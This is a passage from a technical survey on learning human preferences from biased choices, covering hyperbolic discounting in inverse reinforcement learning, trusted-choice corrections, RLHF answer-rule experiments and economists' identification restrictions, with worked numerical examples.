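They accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has almost certainly made an error. Price is a standard that doesn't depend on how the customer sees the options. The objection is stronger when no such standard exists, as in a choice between cake and fruit.

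One reply is that the analyst doesn't need a hidden preference. Bernheim says that the framework he developed with Rangel defines welfare in terms of choice, without reference to well-being or underlying objectives. Infante and colleagues still consider it similar to purification, because it discards choices made with impaired reasoning. But the framework can leave options unranked, so the analyst doesn't have to invent a preference for Joe. A learner that used it would often end up with an incomplete ranking instead of a reward function.

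*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that structural rationality can explain what purified preferences are without an inner rational agent. This answers the psychological objection, but requiring consistency won't always single out one set of preferences. The mug's owner could become consistent by valuing it at either $3.12 or $7.12.

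Hausman also replied to the criticism. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer him in *‘On the Econ within’*, where they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. By their account, he thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what makes someone's life go well, though satisfying them is not itself what makes it go well. So he would correct preferences to get better evidence of well-being.

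Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call *regularisation*. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The doctor may fit a consistent model to those answers because the decision requires one, without claiming that the patient secretly had the preferences in the model. A preference learner could do the same, but its designer could no longer call the choices that don't fit the model mistakes.

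### Whether a few labels are enough

If people do have preferences to recover, we need to know how many examples someone must label. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario.

In the optimistic case, people label a few examples, such as an instance of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. They might also add general statements, such as that people often fail to think of options they have never seen. The program uses these to form roughly correct ideas of preferences, beliefs and biases. It can then learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and fiction. Without the labels, it would treat those texts only as more behaviour to predict, just as a listener might predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it.

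In the pessimistic scenario, biases are too varied for a few examples to define them. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias differ greatly from it and from each other. The program's categories work on the labelled examples but go badly wrong elsewhere, and each new label helps only with similar cases. A more intelligent program would have the same problem, just as an ideal image classifier would fail if its training labels left the categories ambiguous.

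Suppose someone labels the person's noon doughnuts as the result of temptation. The program might correctly recognise a similar pattern in the person's late-night phone use, but it might also wrongly infer that all sweet food is a mistake, including the cake the person orders weeks ahead for a birthday.

People interpret each other's wishes and mistakes fairly easily, which seems to favour optimism. Armstrong responds that this ability may be so entangled with the rest of human thinking that a program couldn't extract it from a few examples. He reports no experiment that would decide between the scenarios. A self-control problem in one task may not appear in another, so a cautious designer would label each kind of task separately.

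In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same values lie behind both, any difference must come from bias, and a learner could use these differences to learn from fewer labels. Martin expects it would still need some. Approval has biases too, and a bias that affected approval and action equally would produce no difference for the learner to detect.

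### Training people to answer as the learner expects

Designers can also change how they collect judgements so that the answers better fit the learner's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves asking people to compare two examples of behaviour and inferring a reward function from their answers.

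The participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1, and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers taught everyone these rewards, so they knew the right answer, but the learning program received only the comparisons.

People can compare paths by adding up the points on each or by considering *regret*, here the value lost through poor decisions. Suppose the goal is ten moves away and going straight there is best. One path makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The other makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. In the noisy-rational model with $\alpha = 1$, someone who adds up points picks the path with the coins 88% of the time. Someone who considers regret picks the direct path 98% of the time, because the detour leads to a final score of at most 36 instead of 40.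 If people chose by regret, a learner that assumed they were adding up points would infer from their choices that they disliked coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one rule or the other and compared them with control groups.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Adding up points | Considering regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Closer to the rule | Closer to the rule |
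| Taught people the rule in the same task | 10 | Closer to the rule | Closer to the rule |
| Taught people the rule, then changed the task | 10 | Closer to the rule | No clear effect |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly closer to the rule | No significant effect |

The display worked even though nobody told participants to use it. But it isn't practical, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function. For the rewording, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or one about good decision-making. In a version of the task with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third rule instead moved people significantly towards considering regret. A designer should therefore test new wording before relying on it.

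People who had learned to calculate regret and then moved to a new task found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to add up points. The researchers suspect that fatigue is why the regret training had no clear effect on the new task. The control group's answers already fitted the regret rule better than trained participants' answers fitted the points rule. In a case like this, changing the learner's assumption may take less effort than training people.

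The altered answers usually produced better reward functions, ones that more often led to near-optimal behaviour. The exception was teaching people to add up points in the same task, which made their answers fit the rule better but made the learned rewards worse. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers judged these differences from graphs, without a statistical test, and most groups had about ten people.

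The experiment also avoids the hardest part of finding trusted choices. Its participants had learned a reward function from the researchers, so they didn't have to work out what they valued. Training can reduce misspecification by getting people to report their judgements in the way the learner assumes, but it wouldn't correct a false belief or show whether someone really wants the doughnut.

### The cost of considered judgements

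To learn what people value, a designer can use slower judgements instead of clicks. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker to interview people face to face and ask them to reconsider inconsistent answers. An interview can reveal a misunderstanding that wouldn't be visible from a click. But it can also lead someone to form a new preference, and then their consistent final answer isn't evidence of what they wanted earlier.

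People may also answer differently because they know how their answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should follow. Such answers may be carefully considered but still not describe what the person wants for themselves.

Better information takes time too. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment spent about twenty minutes on each question, and at that rate 50 judgements would take nearly 17 hours. Adding a question or two to check whether the person understood their options would take much less time. This wouldn't improve the choice, but it would help the designer decide whether to trust it.

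### Where to collect trusted choices

Trusted choices are hard to collect, so designers have a reason to collect them wherever that is easiest. Suppose a designer can collect only 50, and the person faces temptation on five kinds of occasion, such as lunches at work and meals while travelling. The office already has a form for ordering lunch in advance, so collecting all 50 there would be convenient. The learner could then estimate the person's reflective café share for office lunches with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but it would have no trusted evidence about the other four occasions.

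With ten choices from each occasion, each estimate would have a standard error of about 14 points. That is imprecise, but if the true share is 75%, ten choices will show a majority for the café 92% of the time. If the person's values turn out to be the same on every occasion, the learner can combine all 50 choices and get the same precision as before. If they differ greatly on one occasion, the learner has some chance of noticing. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the largest errors occur where nobody has provided labels, which is another reason to spread the choices out.

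It is sometimes better to concentrate trusted choices on certain occasions than to spread them evenly. A designer who knows that the person is rarely tempted while travelling can rely on ordinary behaviour there and collect the trusted choices elsewhere. When nobody knows where the bias occurs, a few trusted choices from each occasion can help find it, and the designer can then collect more where trusted and ordinary behaviour disagree.

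Read and van Leeuwen varied the time of choosing separately from the time of eating, and their design offers a way to collect unbiased choices about situations in which people are usually biased. A designer could ask the person after dinner what they would like for lunch on a day when they expect to be very hungry. Temptation normally affects what people choose at such a meal, but this person would be choosing while neither hungry nor near the doughnuts. The designer would still have to assume that someone who has just eaten can judge what they will want when hungry.

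## Inferring preferences together with a known kind of bias

A designer may have no reliable examples of people's choices but still have a good idea of how people go wrong. For example, someone who plans to eat well and then buys a doughnut may be giving too much weight to immediate rewards. If the designer can write this tendency as a formula with one or two unknown numbers, a learner can try to estimate those numbers and the reward function together, using only biased choices. Evans and colleagues built a learner of this kind for two sources of error, temptation and false beliefs.

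### Temptation as a discount curve

Their model of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward that is $d$ steps away counts for only a fraction of its full value:

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly the person discounts. Suppose $k = 1$ and each step is a day. The person takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 counts as only \$55. If both payments are 30 days further away, the \$100 counts as \$3.23 and the \$110 as \$3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the \$100.

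Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every step of delay. Delaying two rewards equally then shrinks both values in the same proportion, so the person never changes their mind about which they prefer just because time has passed.

People who discount hyperbolically also differ in whether they expect to change their minds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising costs 16 one step later, and its benefits are worth 30 one step after that. With $k = 1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

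$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they would rather go home. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this, so they buy the membership and never exercise, whereas a *sophisticated* planner foresees it and doesn't buy one.

Evans and colleagues' paper shows the same difference in a simulated neighbourhood. A naive diner takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated diner with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The naive diner's route would make little sense for someone who had wanted doughnuts all along, because an identical doughnut shop was closer to the starting point.

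### Estimating everything together

Evans and colleagues describe a person by their rewards $U$, their beliefs about the world $p$, their discount strength $k$, their noise parameter $\alpha$ and their type $Y$, which says whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. The learner weighs every combination against the observed actions:

$$P(U, p, k, \alpha, Y \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid U, p, k, \alpha, Y)\; P(U, p, k, \alpha, Y)$$

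Before it is given any data on actions, the model treats all values within set limits as equally likely. Each restaurant has one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting now and disappointing afterwards. The person may also be wrong about which restaurants are open, and they update their beliefs as they observe more.

The learner's conclusions about bias and preferences depend on each other. From the naive diner's route, it infers that the person either acts very randomly or is naive. If they are naive, the café's total reward must be higher than the doughnut shop's, or they wouldn't have set out for the café. But it can't be much higher, or they wouldn't have given in to the doughnut shop.

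If the person takes the longer route and a noodle shop along it is closed, the learner considers that they may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The route is therefore evidence that they like noodles only to the extent that they expected the shop to be open.

### Two doughnut meals and one café meal

In the researchers' main test, the learner observes three trips by the same person. Two end at the doughnut shop and one, by the longer route, ends at the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the person prefers the café, whereas a learner that only counted visits would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts.

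The detour makes the difference, and some invented probabilities show how. Suppose that a café-lover who discounts hyperbolically would make each of the doughnut trips with probability 0.7 and the detour with probability 0.5. Suppose that a doughnut-lover would make each of the doughnut trips with probability 0.9 but the detour, which they could make only by mistake, with probability 0.2. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the person is a café-lover is

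$$\frac{0.7^2 \times 0.5}{0.7^2 \times 0.5 + 0.9^2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.60$$

If a doughnut-lover would make the detour only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 0.86. This matches Evans and colleagues' finding that the model favoured the café more strongly when they gave high noise a lower prior probability.

A version of their model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person prefers doughnuts. It could only account for the detour as noise, which also made its predictions of the person's next trips very uncertain.

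The result shows that a learner can reasonably favour the less frequent choice, but 0.59 is not much better than even odds. That figure depends on how much noise the designer expects, so two designers could get noticeably different answers from the same three trips.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues compared the model's answer with people's judgements, because nobody can check it against the true preferences of an imaginary diner. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

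In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive diner's route or the sophisticated diner's. They had already seen two trips suggesting that the diner liked the café, and they knew that the diner had accurate information. They rated four explanations for the route from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive diner's route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated diner's, above explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk.

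The second experiment left out the earlier trips and allowed that the diner might be misinformed. The researchers asked 31 people to explain the first route in their own words and 40 to explain the second, then sorted the answers into categories. The three most plausible categories for each route were the same for people and the model. Both also ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, which explains these routes only if the rewards lie within a narrow range.

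In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two doughnut trips and the café trip, and 54% inferred that the diner preferred the café. The researchers present this as agreement with the model's probability of 59%, but it is weak evidence. Their reported margin of 7 points includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14 points. It is also a mistake to compare the share of people who chose an answer with a probability, because if everyone had thought the café 59% likely, all of them would have picked it.

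The first two experiments support the model better, because they show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation and false beliefs. But the judges and the researchers could share a mistaken view of human behaviour. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### What replaces the trusted choices

When no choices are known to be unbiased, the learner has to compare choices across situations. A bias described by a formula with one or two unknown numbers can produce only certain patterns of choices, and a person's tastes would usually produce different ones. For example, hyperbolic discounting predicts that preferences can reverse as a temptation gets closer, so observing someone at several distances from the temptation can separate the bias from the reward.

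Suppose a doughnut gives pleasure worth 10 when the person eats it, while a café meal gives a benefit worth 18.3 one step later. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the person picks the café 30% of the time when choosing at the counter and 75% of the time when choosing one step ahead, as in the running example. We can compare this person with a doughnut-lover who discounts exponentially, halving the value of a reward for each step of delay.

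| When the person chooses | Café share, hyperbolic café-lover | Café share, exponential doughnut-lover |
|---|---|---|
| At the counter | 30% | 30% |
| One step ahead | 75% | 40% |
| Two steps ahead | 78% | 45% |
| Ten steps ahead | 65% | 50% |

Choices made at the counter would not distinguish these two people, however many we observed, but 20 choices made one step ahead usually would. The exponential doughnut-lover never chooses the café more than half the time, though the share approaches one half as the meal gets further away, because distant rewards matter less and noise matters more.

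This is a problem for a learner in the version of the running example with no trusted set. All 950 choices it observes come from someone who is hungry and can smell the doughnuts, so they don't differ in the way that would reveal the bias. Knowing that the person discounts hyperbolically doesn't help much if the learner observes them only at the counter.

By choosing the formula, the designer also makes the normative assumption that the undiscounted rewards are what the person values and that the discounting is a bias.

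### Other kinds of bias

The same approach works for other biases that a designer can write down. In slides on this work, Evans and colleagues describe a hiker, John, who chooses between a short peak and a more spectacular tall one with a small risk of disaster. John judges the risk by imagining a number of possible climbs. If the risk is 1% and he imagines ten climbs, there is a 90% chance that none of them ends in disaster, in which case he chooses as if there were no risk. A learner that assumed he had weighed the risk properly would overestimate how much he wanted the view. In the model, John can also imagine a very large number of climbs, which makes him almost rational, so the learner doesn't have to infer a bias.

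Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study limited attention. Their simulated drivers choose which objects to track, balancing the benefit of a better plan against the effort of tracking more objects. A bias can make drivers more or less likely to pay attention to some kinds of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

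The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases, recorded 125 drives by each across 25 scenes, and estimated the biases from the drives. They could estimate a bias towards ignoring traffic cones fairly well, but one towards ignoring parked cars was harder. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times that for hitting a cone, and the collision ended the drive, so drivers usually paid attention to parked cars despite the bias. It may therefore be hardest to learn about a bias in the situations where acting on it would have the worst consequences.

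Banerjee and colleagues gave their learner the reward function, so it had to infer only the biases. Their results therefore don't show whether a learner could infer the reward function and the biases together, which is harder.

### When the right formula isn't enough

A learner can fail to identify the reward function even if it has unlimited data and knows the exact form and strength of the bias. Skalse and Abate prove this for naive and sophisticated planners with hyperbolic discounting. In nearly every environment with a fixed limit on its length, for any reward function, a second reward function produces the same behaviour but has a different best course of action under exponential discounting.

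We can see how this happens by changing the rewards in the gym example:

| | Original person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Leaving the gym without exercising | 0 | −30 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |

At the gym, the second person's reward is 30 lower whether they exercise or leave, so the difference between the two options is the same as before. At the start, that loss counts as 15, and the extra 15 from buying the membership cancels it. The two people therefore behave identically whether they are naive or sophisticated. Without discounting, however, the original person does best by joining and exercising, for a total of 13. The second person would get −2 from doing so and should stay at home.

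The second person is rather strange, since few people enjoy buying a membership and then suffer a large penalty whatever they do at the gym. Evans and colleagues' restaurant model excludes such people because only the restaurants carry significant rewards. This restriction is sensible for choosing lunch, but it makes the model's success depend on assumptions about rewards as well as about the bias.

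### The restrictions economists use

Economists have had to make similar assumptions to separate what people want from what they believe. In a task with ten situations and two actions in each, the researcher can estimate ten independent probabilities from behaviour, but there are 20 unknown rewards and 180 unknown numbers describing the person's beliefs about where each action leads. Rawat and Rust describe the main restrictions that researchers impose to make the problem solvable.

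| Restriction | What researchers assume | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations | People's beliefs match the real probabilities | Someone walks to a shop that has closed |
| Known discount factor | Researchers know how much people discount the future | Someone discounts more strongly when a reward is near |
| Parametric rewards | Rewards follow a formula with few unknown numbers | The formula leaves out something the person cares about |
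| Anchor action | One action in each situation has a known reward | Researchers choose the wrong value |

If researchers know the beliefs and the discount factor, and assume the reward of one action in every situation (the anchor), there are exactly as many unknown rewards left as behaviour can determine. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the anchor was the choice to stop reading, which the researchers assumed was worth nothing. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and its predictions may fail when circumstances change.

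Assuming rational expectations would be a problem here because it rules out false beliefs by definition. A learner that made this assumption couldn't conclude that the diner was unaware the noodle shop was closed. Evans and colleagues avoid this restriction, but they have to rely more on the learner's starting weights.

Sometimes researchers can do the opposite, assuming what people want and inferring their beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, which let them infer the servers' beliefs about where to serve. They attribute the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. This works in tennis because nobody doubts the goal, but there is no agreed measure of success when someone chooses lunch.

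Observing people in different circumstances can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. They also cite work showing that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. But these results assume that people optimise, and Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on people who don't.

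Researchers can also test the assumptions by checking whether the model still predicts behaviour when the circumstances change. In a field experiment that the survey cites, a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment changed people's behaviour. This is a harder test than predicting more behaviour of the same kind, so passing it is better evidence that the inferred preferences are right.

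### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan show in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. In one of their simulated worlds, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a distant reward worth 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. A learner that knows about this short-sightedness can therefore infer the nearer reward's value from the short-sighted person's behaviour, but not from the rational person's.

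Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person would always pick the café, whether its lead was 0.1 or 3. With $\alpha = 1$, a noisy person would pick it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so how often they make mistakes shows how strongly they prefer the café. The learner has to know $\alpha$ to use this information.

The researchers tested several biases, each created by changing one part of the standard calculation for finding the best action. For example, they made simulated people too optimistic about outcomes, too confident in their control over events, or too focused on the near future. In small random tasks with 64 candidate reward functions, the learner did better with a biased person than with a rational one for at least one strength of every type of bias but one. The exception was a model of people who feel losses and gains unequally and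 become less sensitive as the amounts grow.

They then simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road, but only if they cared a lot about speed.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability the learner gave the true reward |
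|---|---|
| Three steps | 50% |
| Five steps | 44% |
| Seven steps | 25%, the same as guessing |

These probabilities are converted from log loss, the researchers' measure of error. The gain matters more when the learner has to drive in new situations, where the four reward functions may call for different behaviour, than in the same traffic, where a good driver would do roughly the same thing whatever the reward.

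The advantage depends on modelling the bias correctly. When the learner treated a biased person as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, the learner still did better than it would have by assuming noisy rationality when it had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting.

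All of these results come from simulated people, each with a single bias that the researchers chose. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate something to a robot, but they haven't tried it. People pretending to be short-sighted might not act the way the learner expects.

### Biases outside the family

A learner that includes only certain biases assigns all its probability to them, even if the real one is missing. The judges in Evans and colleagues' study rated a desire for variety as one possible explanation of a route. Someone who likes variety might well eat two doughnut meals and one café meal without being tempted or misinformed. A model that left out variety would have to attribute the same trips to something else.

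If none of the biases in the learner's model fits the behaviour well, the learner will usually infer that the person acts very randomly, as the model without discounting did for the detour. A high estimate of noise is therefore a reason to suspect that the model is missing something.

But a wrong family can also fit perfectly. In the running example, temptation biases choices at the counter but not orders placed the evening before. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$, and treats the evening order as one step ahead, can reproduce both the 30% and the 75% with the rewards of 10 and 18.3 used above. It correctly infers that the person prefers the café, but it estimates the café's lead as 8.3 instead of 1.10. A system that relied on this estimate would send the person on a long walk to the café when they would prefer a doughnut nearby.

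More varied observations could reveal this error. The hyperbolic model predicts that the café's share will fall to 65% for orders placed ten steps ahead, but the person in the running example would still pick the café 75% of the time. About 400 such orders would show the difference clearly, though people may never order lunch that far ahead.

Even a real hyperbolic pattern may not come from temptation. The working paper *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* presents evidence that, in choices about money, the pattern reflects mistakes people make because delayed payments are hard to evaluate. If so, a learner that estimated $k$ from someone's financial decisions and used it to correct their lunch choices would be correcting for a difficult calculation that choosing a doughnut doesn't require. The evidence doesn't show that the pull of food works the same way.

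A designer could respond by adding more biases to the model. This makes it less likely that the real bias is missing, but it also gives the learner more ways to explain the same choices. Even with only a few kinds of error to consider, the learner's confidence about the café was only 59% after three trips.

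## Learning an unknown bias from a few trusted cases

A learner can correct for a bias without a formula for it if it can measure the bias. Suppose a person chooses between the same two options both in conditions the designer trusts and in conditions that distort the choice. The learner can infer the person's preference from the trusted choices, then measure the bias as the difference between that preference and what the person does in the distorting conditions. It can then remove the same amount of bias from choices in other tasks, where it has no trusted data.

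This last step depends on the transfer assumption, and the comparison before it depends on the trusted choices coming from someone who wants the same things. Economists have applied versions of the method to pension plans and shopping, and machine learning researchers have applied it to simulated people.

### The correction in the running example

The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability of choosing an option divided by the probability of not choosing it. On reflection, the person picks the café 75% of the time, which gives odds of 3. When tempted, they pick it 30% of the time, which gives odds of about 0.43. Temptation therefore divides the odds by

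$$\frac{0.75/0.25}{0.30/0.70} = 7$$

Now suppose that the same person often chooses after work between going swimming and watching television. The learner has only seen them choose when they were tired and the television was already on, and they went swimming 45% of the time. If temptation divides the odds by 7 here too, the odds without it are

$$7 \times \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 5.7$$

This corresponds to going swimming 85% of the time. Without the correction, the learner would have concluded that the person slightly prefers television.

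In the noisy-rational model with $\alpha = 1$, the log odds equal the difference in reward. Dividing the odds by 7 therefore has the same effect as adding $\ln 7$, about 1.95, to the reward of the tempting option. The tired choices suggest that television is better by 0.20, but after the correction they suggest that swimming is better by 1.75.

The learner could have measured the bias in percentage points instead. Temptation lowers the café's share by 45 points, and adding 45 points to the swimming share gives 90%, compared with 85% using odds. If the person had gone swimming 60% of the time, adding 45 points would give an impossible 105%, while the odds method would give 91%. Odds avoid impossible answers, but that doesn't prove that temptation changes the odds by the same factor in both cases. The single café comparison fits either scale, so the choice of scale is part of the transfer assumption.

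The learner also has to identify the tempting option correctly. If it treated swimming as the temptation, it would divide the odds by 7 instead of multiplying them and estimate that the person would choose to swim only 10% of the time.

### What a small trusted set does to the answer

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the reflective share exactly. Suppose it has only 20 trusted choices, 15 of them for the café. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds is then

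$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{5}} \approx 0.52$$

The 95% range for the correction factor is about 2.5 to 19. Applying this range to the evenings after work gives a swimming share of roughly 68% to 94%. The learner can be fairly sure that the person prefers swimming, but swimming's lead in reward could be anything from 0.7 to 2.8.

More tempted choices would hardly reduce the standard error. With 950 of them, uncertainty in the tempted share raises it only from 0.516 to 0.521, so nearly all of it comes from the 20 trusted choices.

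The range of 68% to 94% also depends on the assumption that temptation is exactly as strong in the evening as at lunch. If temptation divided the evening odds by only 3, the person's true share would be 71%. If the evening choices weren't biased at all, the true share would be 45%, which is far outside the range, and the learner would assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

For some decisions, a rough match is enough. The learner is right that the person prefers swimming as long as temptation divides the evening odds of swimming by more than about 1.2. But if the person went swimming only 15% of the time, a factor of 7 would give a corrected share of 55%, and a factor of 5 would give 47%. The conclusion would depend on the difference between those factors, which 20 trusted choices can't detect.

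### Learning a whole planner

One number can describe how temptation affects a choice between two meals, but not the mistakes someone makes while planning a long route. Shah and colleagues therefore used a neural network to represent the person's whole planning process. The network receives a map and a set of rewards and predicts what the person will do in each position. Its structure is based on value iteration, a standard procedure for calculating the best action in a small simulated world.

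They tested it on simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. A step sometimes failed and sent the person sideways. One person was unbiased. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted person, an overconfident person who underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident person who overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

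Shah and colleagues tried two ways of learning the planner. The known-reward method follows the same steps as the café calculation. They trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations, along with the true rewards, until it reproduced the behaviour. They then fixed the network and, for 1,000 other demonstrations, searched for the rewards that made its predictions match what the person did.

The near-optimal-start method uses no known rewards. The researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner on 7,000 simulated examples, then used it to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 biased demonstrations. They then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Starting near optimal behaviour makes the learner less likely to infer the opposite of the person's rewards.

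To score each method, they calculated the best behaviour for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over the twelve simulated people.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Known rewards for 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Joint training from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Assuming noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assuming optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
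| Joint training without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming one, but the advantage varied a lot. For the noisy version of the naive discounter, the known-reward method scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for assuming noisy rationality. For the noisy overconfident person, assuming noisy rationality did better, at 84.1% compared with 79.2%. The known-reward method also scored lower than the near-optimal start in several cases, even though it had more information. Shah and colleagues think this is because most of their simulated people were close to optimal.

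The version without the near-optimal start predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72% of the unbiased person's actions, compared with 64% for joint training with that start and 62% for the known-reward method. But its inferred rewards were almost useless, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

### The cost of an approximate planner

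A neural network only approximates planning, and this lowered the scores considerably. For the unbiased person, both learning methods scored roughly 87%, compared with 98.1% when an exact calculation replaced the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

Their detailed results support this for people without noise. An exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour beat the known-reward method for all five biases. For the naive discounter, for example, it scored 96.1% against 91.1%. With noisy people it often failed badly, and its average over all twelve was only 71.9%. So in these mazes, ignoring noise hurt the learner more than ignoring bias did.

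The mazes probably made bias look less harmful than it usually is. The researchers point out that someone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a system can score well by going there and staying. But in the running example, the tempted person usually ends up at the worse option, so assuming optimal behaviour gives the wrong answer.

Starting the planner near optimal would cause the same problem there. If the training data include only tempted choices, the explanation closest to optimal behaviour is that the person prefers doughnuts. In his interview with Filan, Shah said he used the starting point to keep the planner near optimal because it was the first approach that occurred to him. The strength of its effect depends on how long training continues. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control. Such a penalty would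 also favour the doughnut explanation.

### Why this did not test scarcity

In the known-reward experiment, 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations came with the true reward, or seven trusted demonstrations for every untrusted one. The running example instead has 19 untrusted choices for every trusted one. Shah and colleagues kept the numbers in their experiment fixed, so we can't tell from it how quickly the method gets worse as trusted cases become scarce.

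Each demonstration was also much more informative than a lunch order, because it showed what the simulated person would do in every square of the maze. Each simulated person used the same planner in every maze, so the transfer assumption was true by design. The experiment shows that a network can learn an unfamiliar bias from thousands of detailed examples when the bias never changes.

Shah called the known-reward version "unrealistic in practice", but later methods such as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still need known rewards. Filan suggested creating tasks with known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the same prize, so a person who follows expected utility theory will value them exactly twice as much as one, which may not be true of two dollars. The designer could create only as many of these tasks as there were tickets to pay for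 them. The method also assumes that people value chances in proportion, which the common answers to the Allais gambles contradict. A bias measured in a game played for tickets may also differ from the one that affects everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch.

### Employees who would ignore the default

Economists often take their trusted choices from different people rather than from the same person at a better moment. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) used data on 9,887 employees of the company where Madrian and Shea had studied automatic pension enrolment. Before April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the plan, and 49.1% did. After that, the company enrolled new employees unless they opted out, and 85.9% stayed in.

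Goldin and Reck call an employee *consistent* if they would make the same choice under both rules, and assume that a consistent employee's choice reflects what they prefer. Each employee faced only one rule, so nobody can say which individuals were consistent, but the researchers could work out how many were. Someone who signed up when the default was to stay out would presumably also have stayed in after automatic enrolment. This means 49.1% of employees would enrol under either rule. By the same reasoning, the 14.1% who opted out of automatic enrolment would stay out under either rule. So 63.2% were consistent, and the share of them who preferred to enrol was

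$$\frac{0.491}{0.491 + 0.141} \approx 0.777$$

The method finds a trusted group without labels on individuals, but it needs assumptions. One is that making an option the default never makes anyone less likely to choose it. If some people did the opposite of whatever default the company set, the data would only show that at least 35% of all employees preferred to enrol. Another is that people hired before and after the change wanted similar things, which is plausible because their pay, age, sex and race were similar.

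The default must also leave people's preferences unchanged. New employees might have read automatic enrolment as advice from the company. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely. If employees had taken it as advice, those who had not been automatically enrolled might have moved their contributions to the new default rate, but they didn't.

### What the other employees want

The remaining 36.8% would have followed whichever default they were given, so their choices are not evidence of whether they wanted to enrol. A learner has to infer their preferences from those of the consistent employees, and Goldin and Reck show how much the result depends on the assumed relationship between the two groups.

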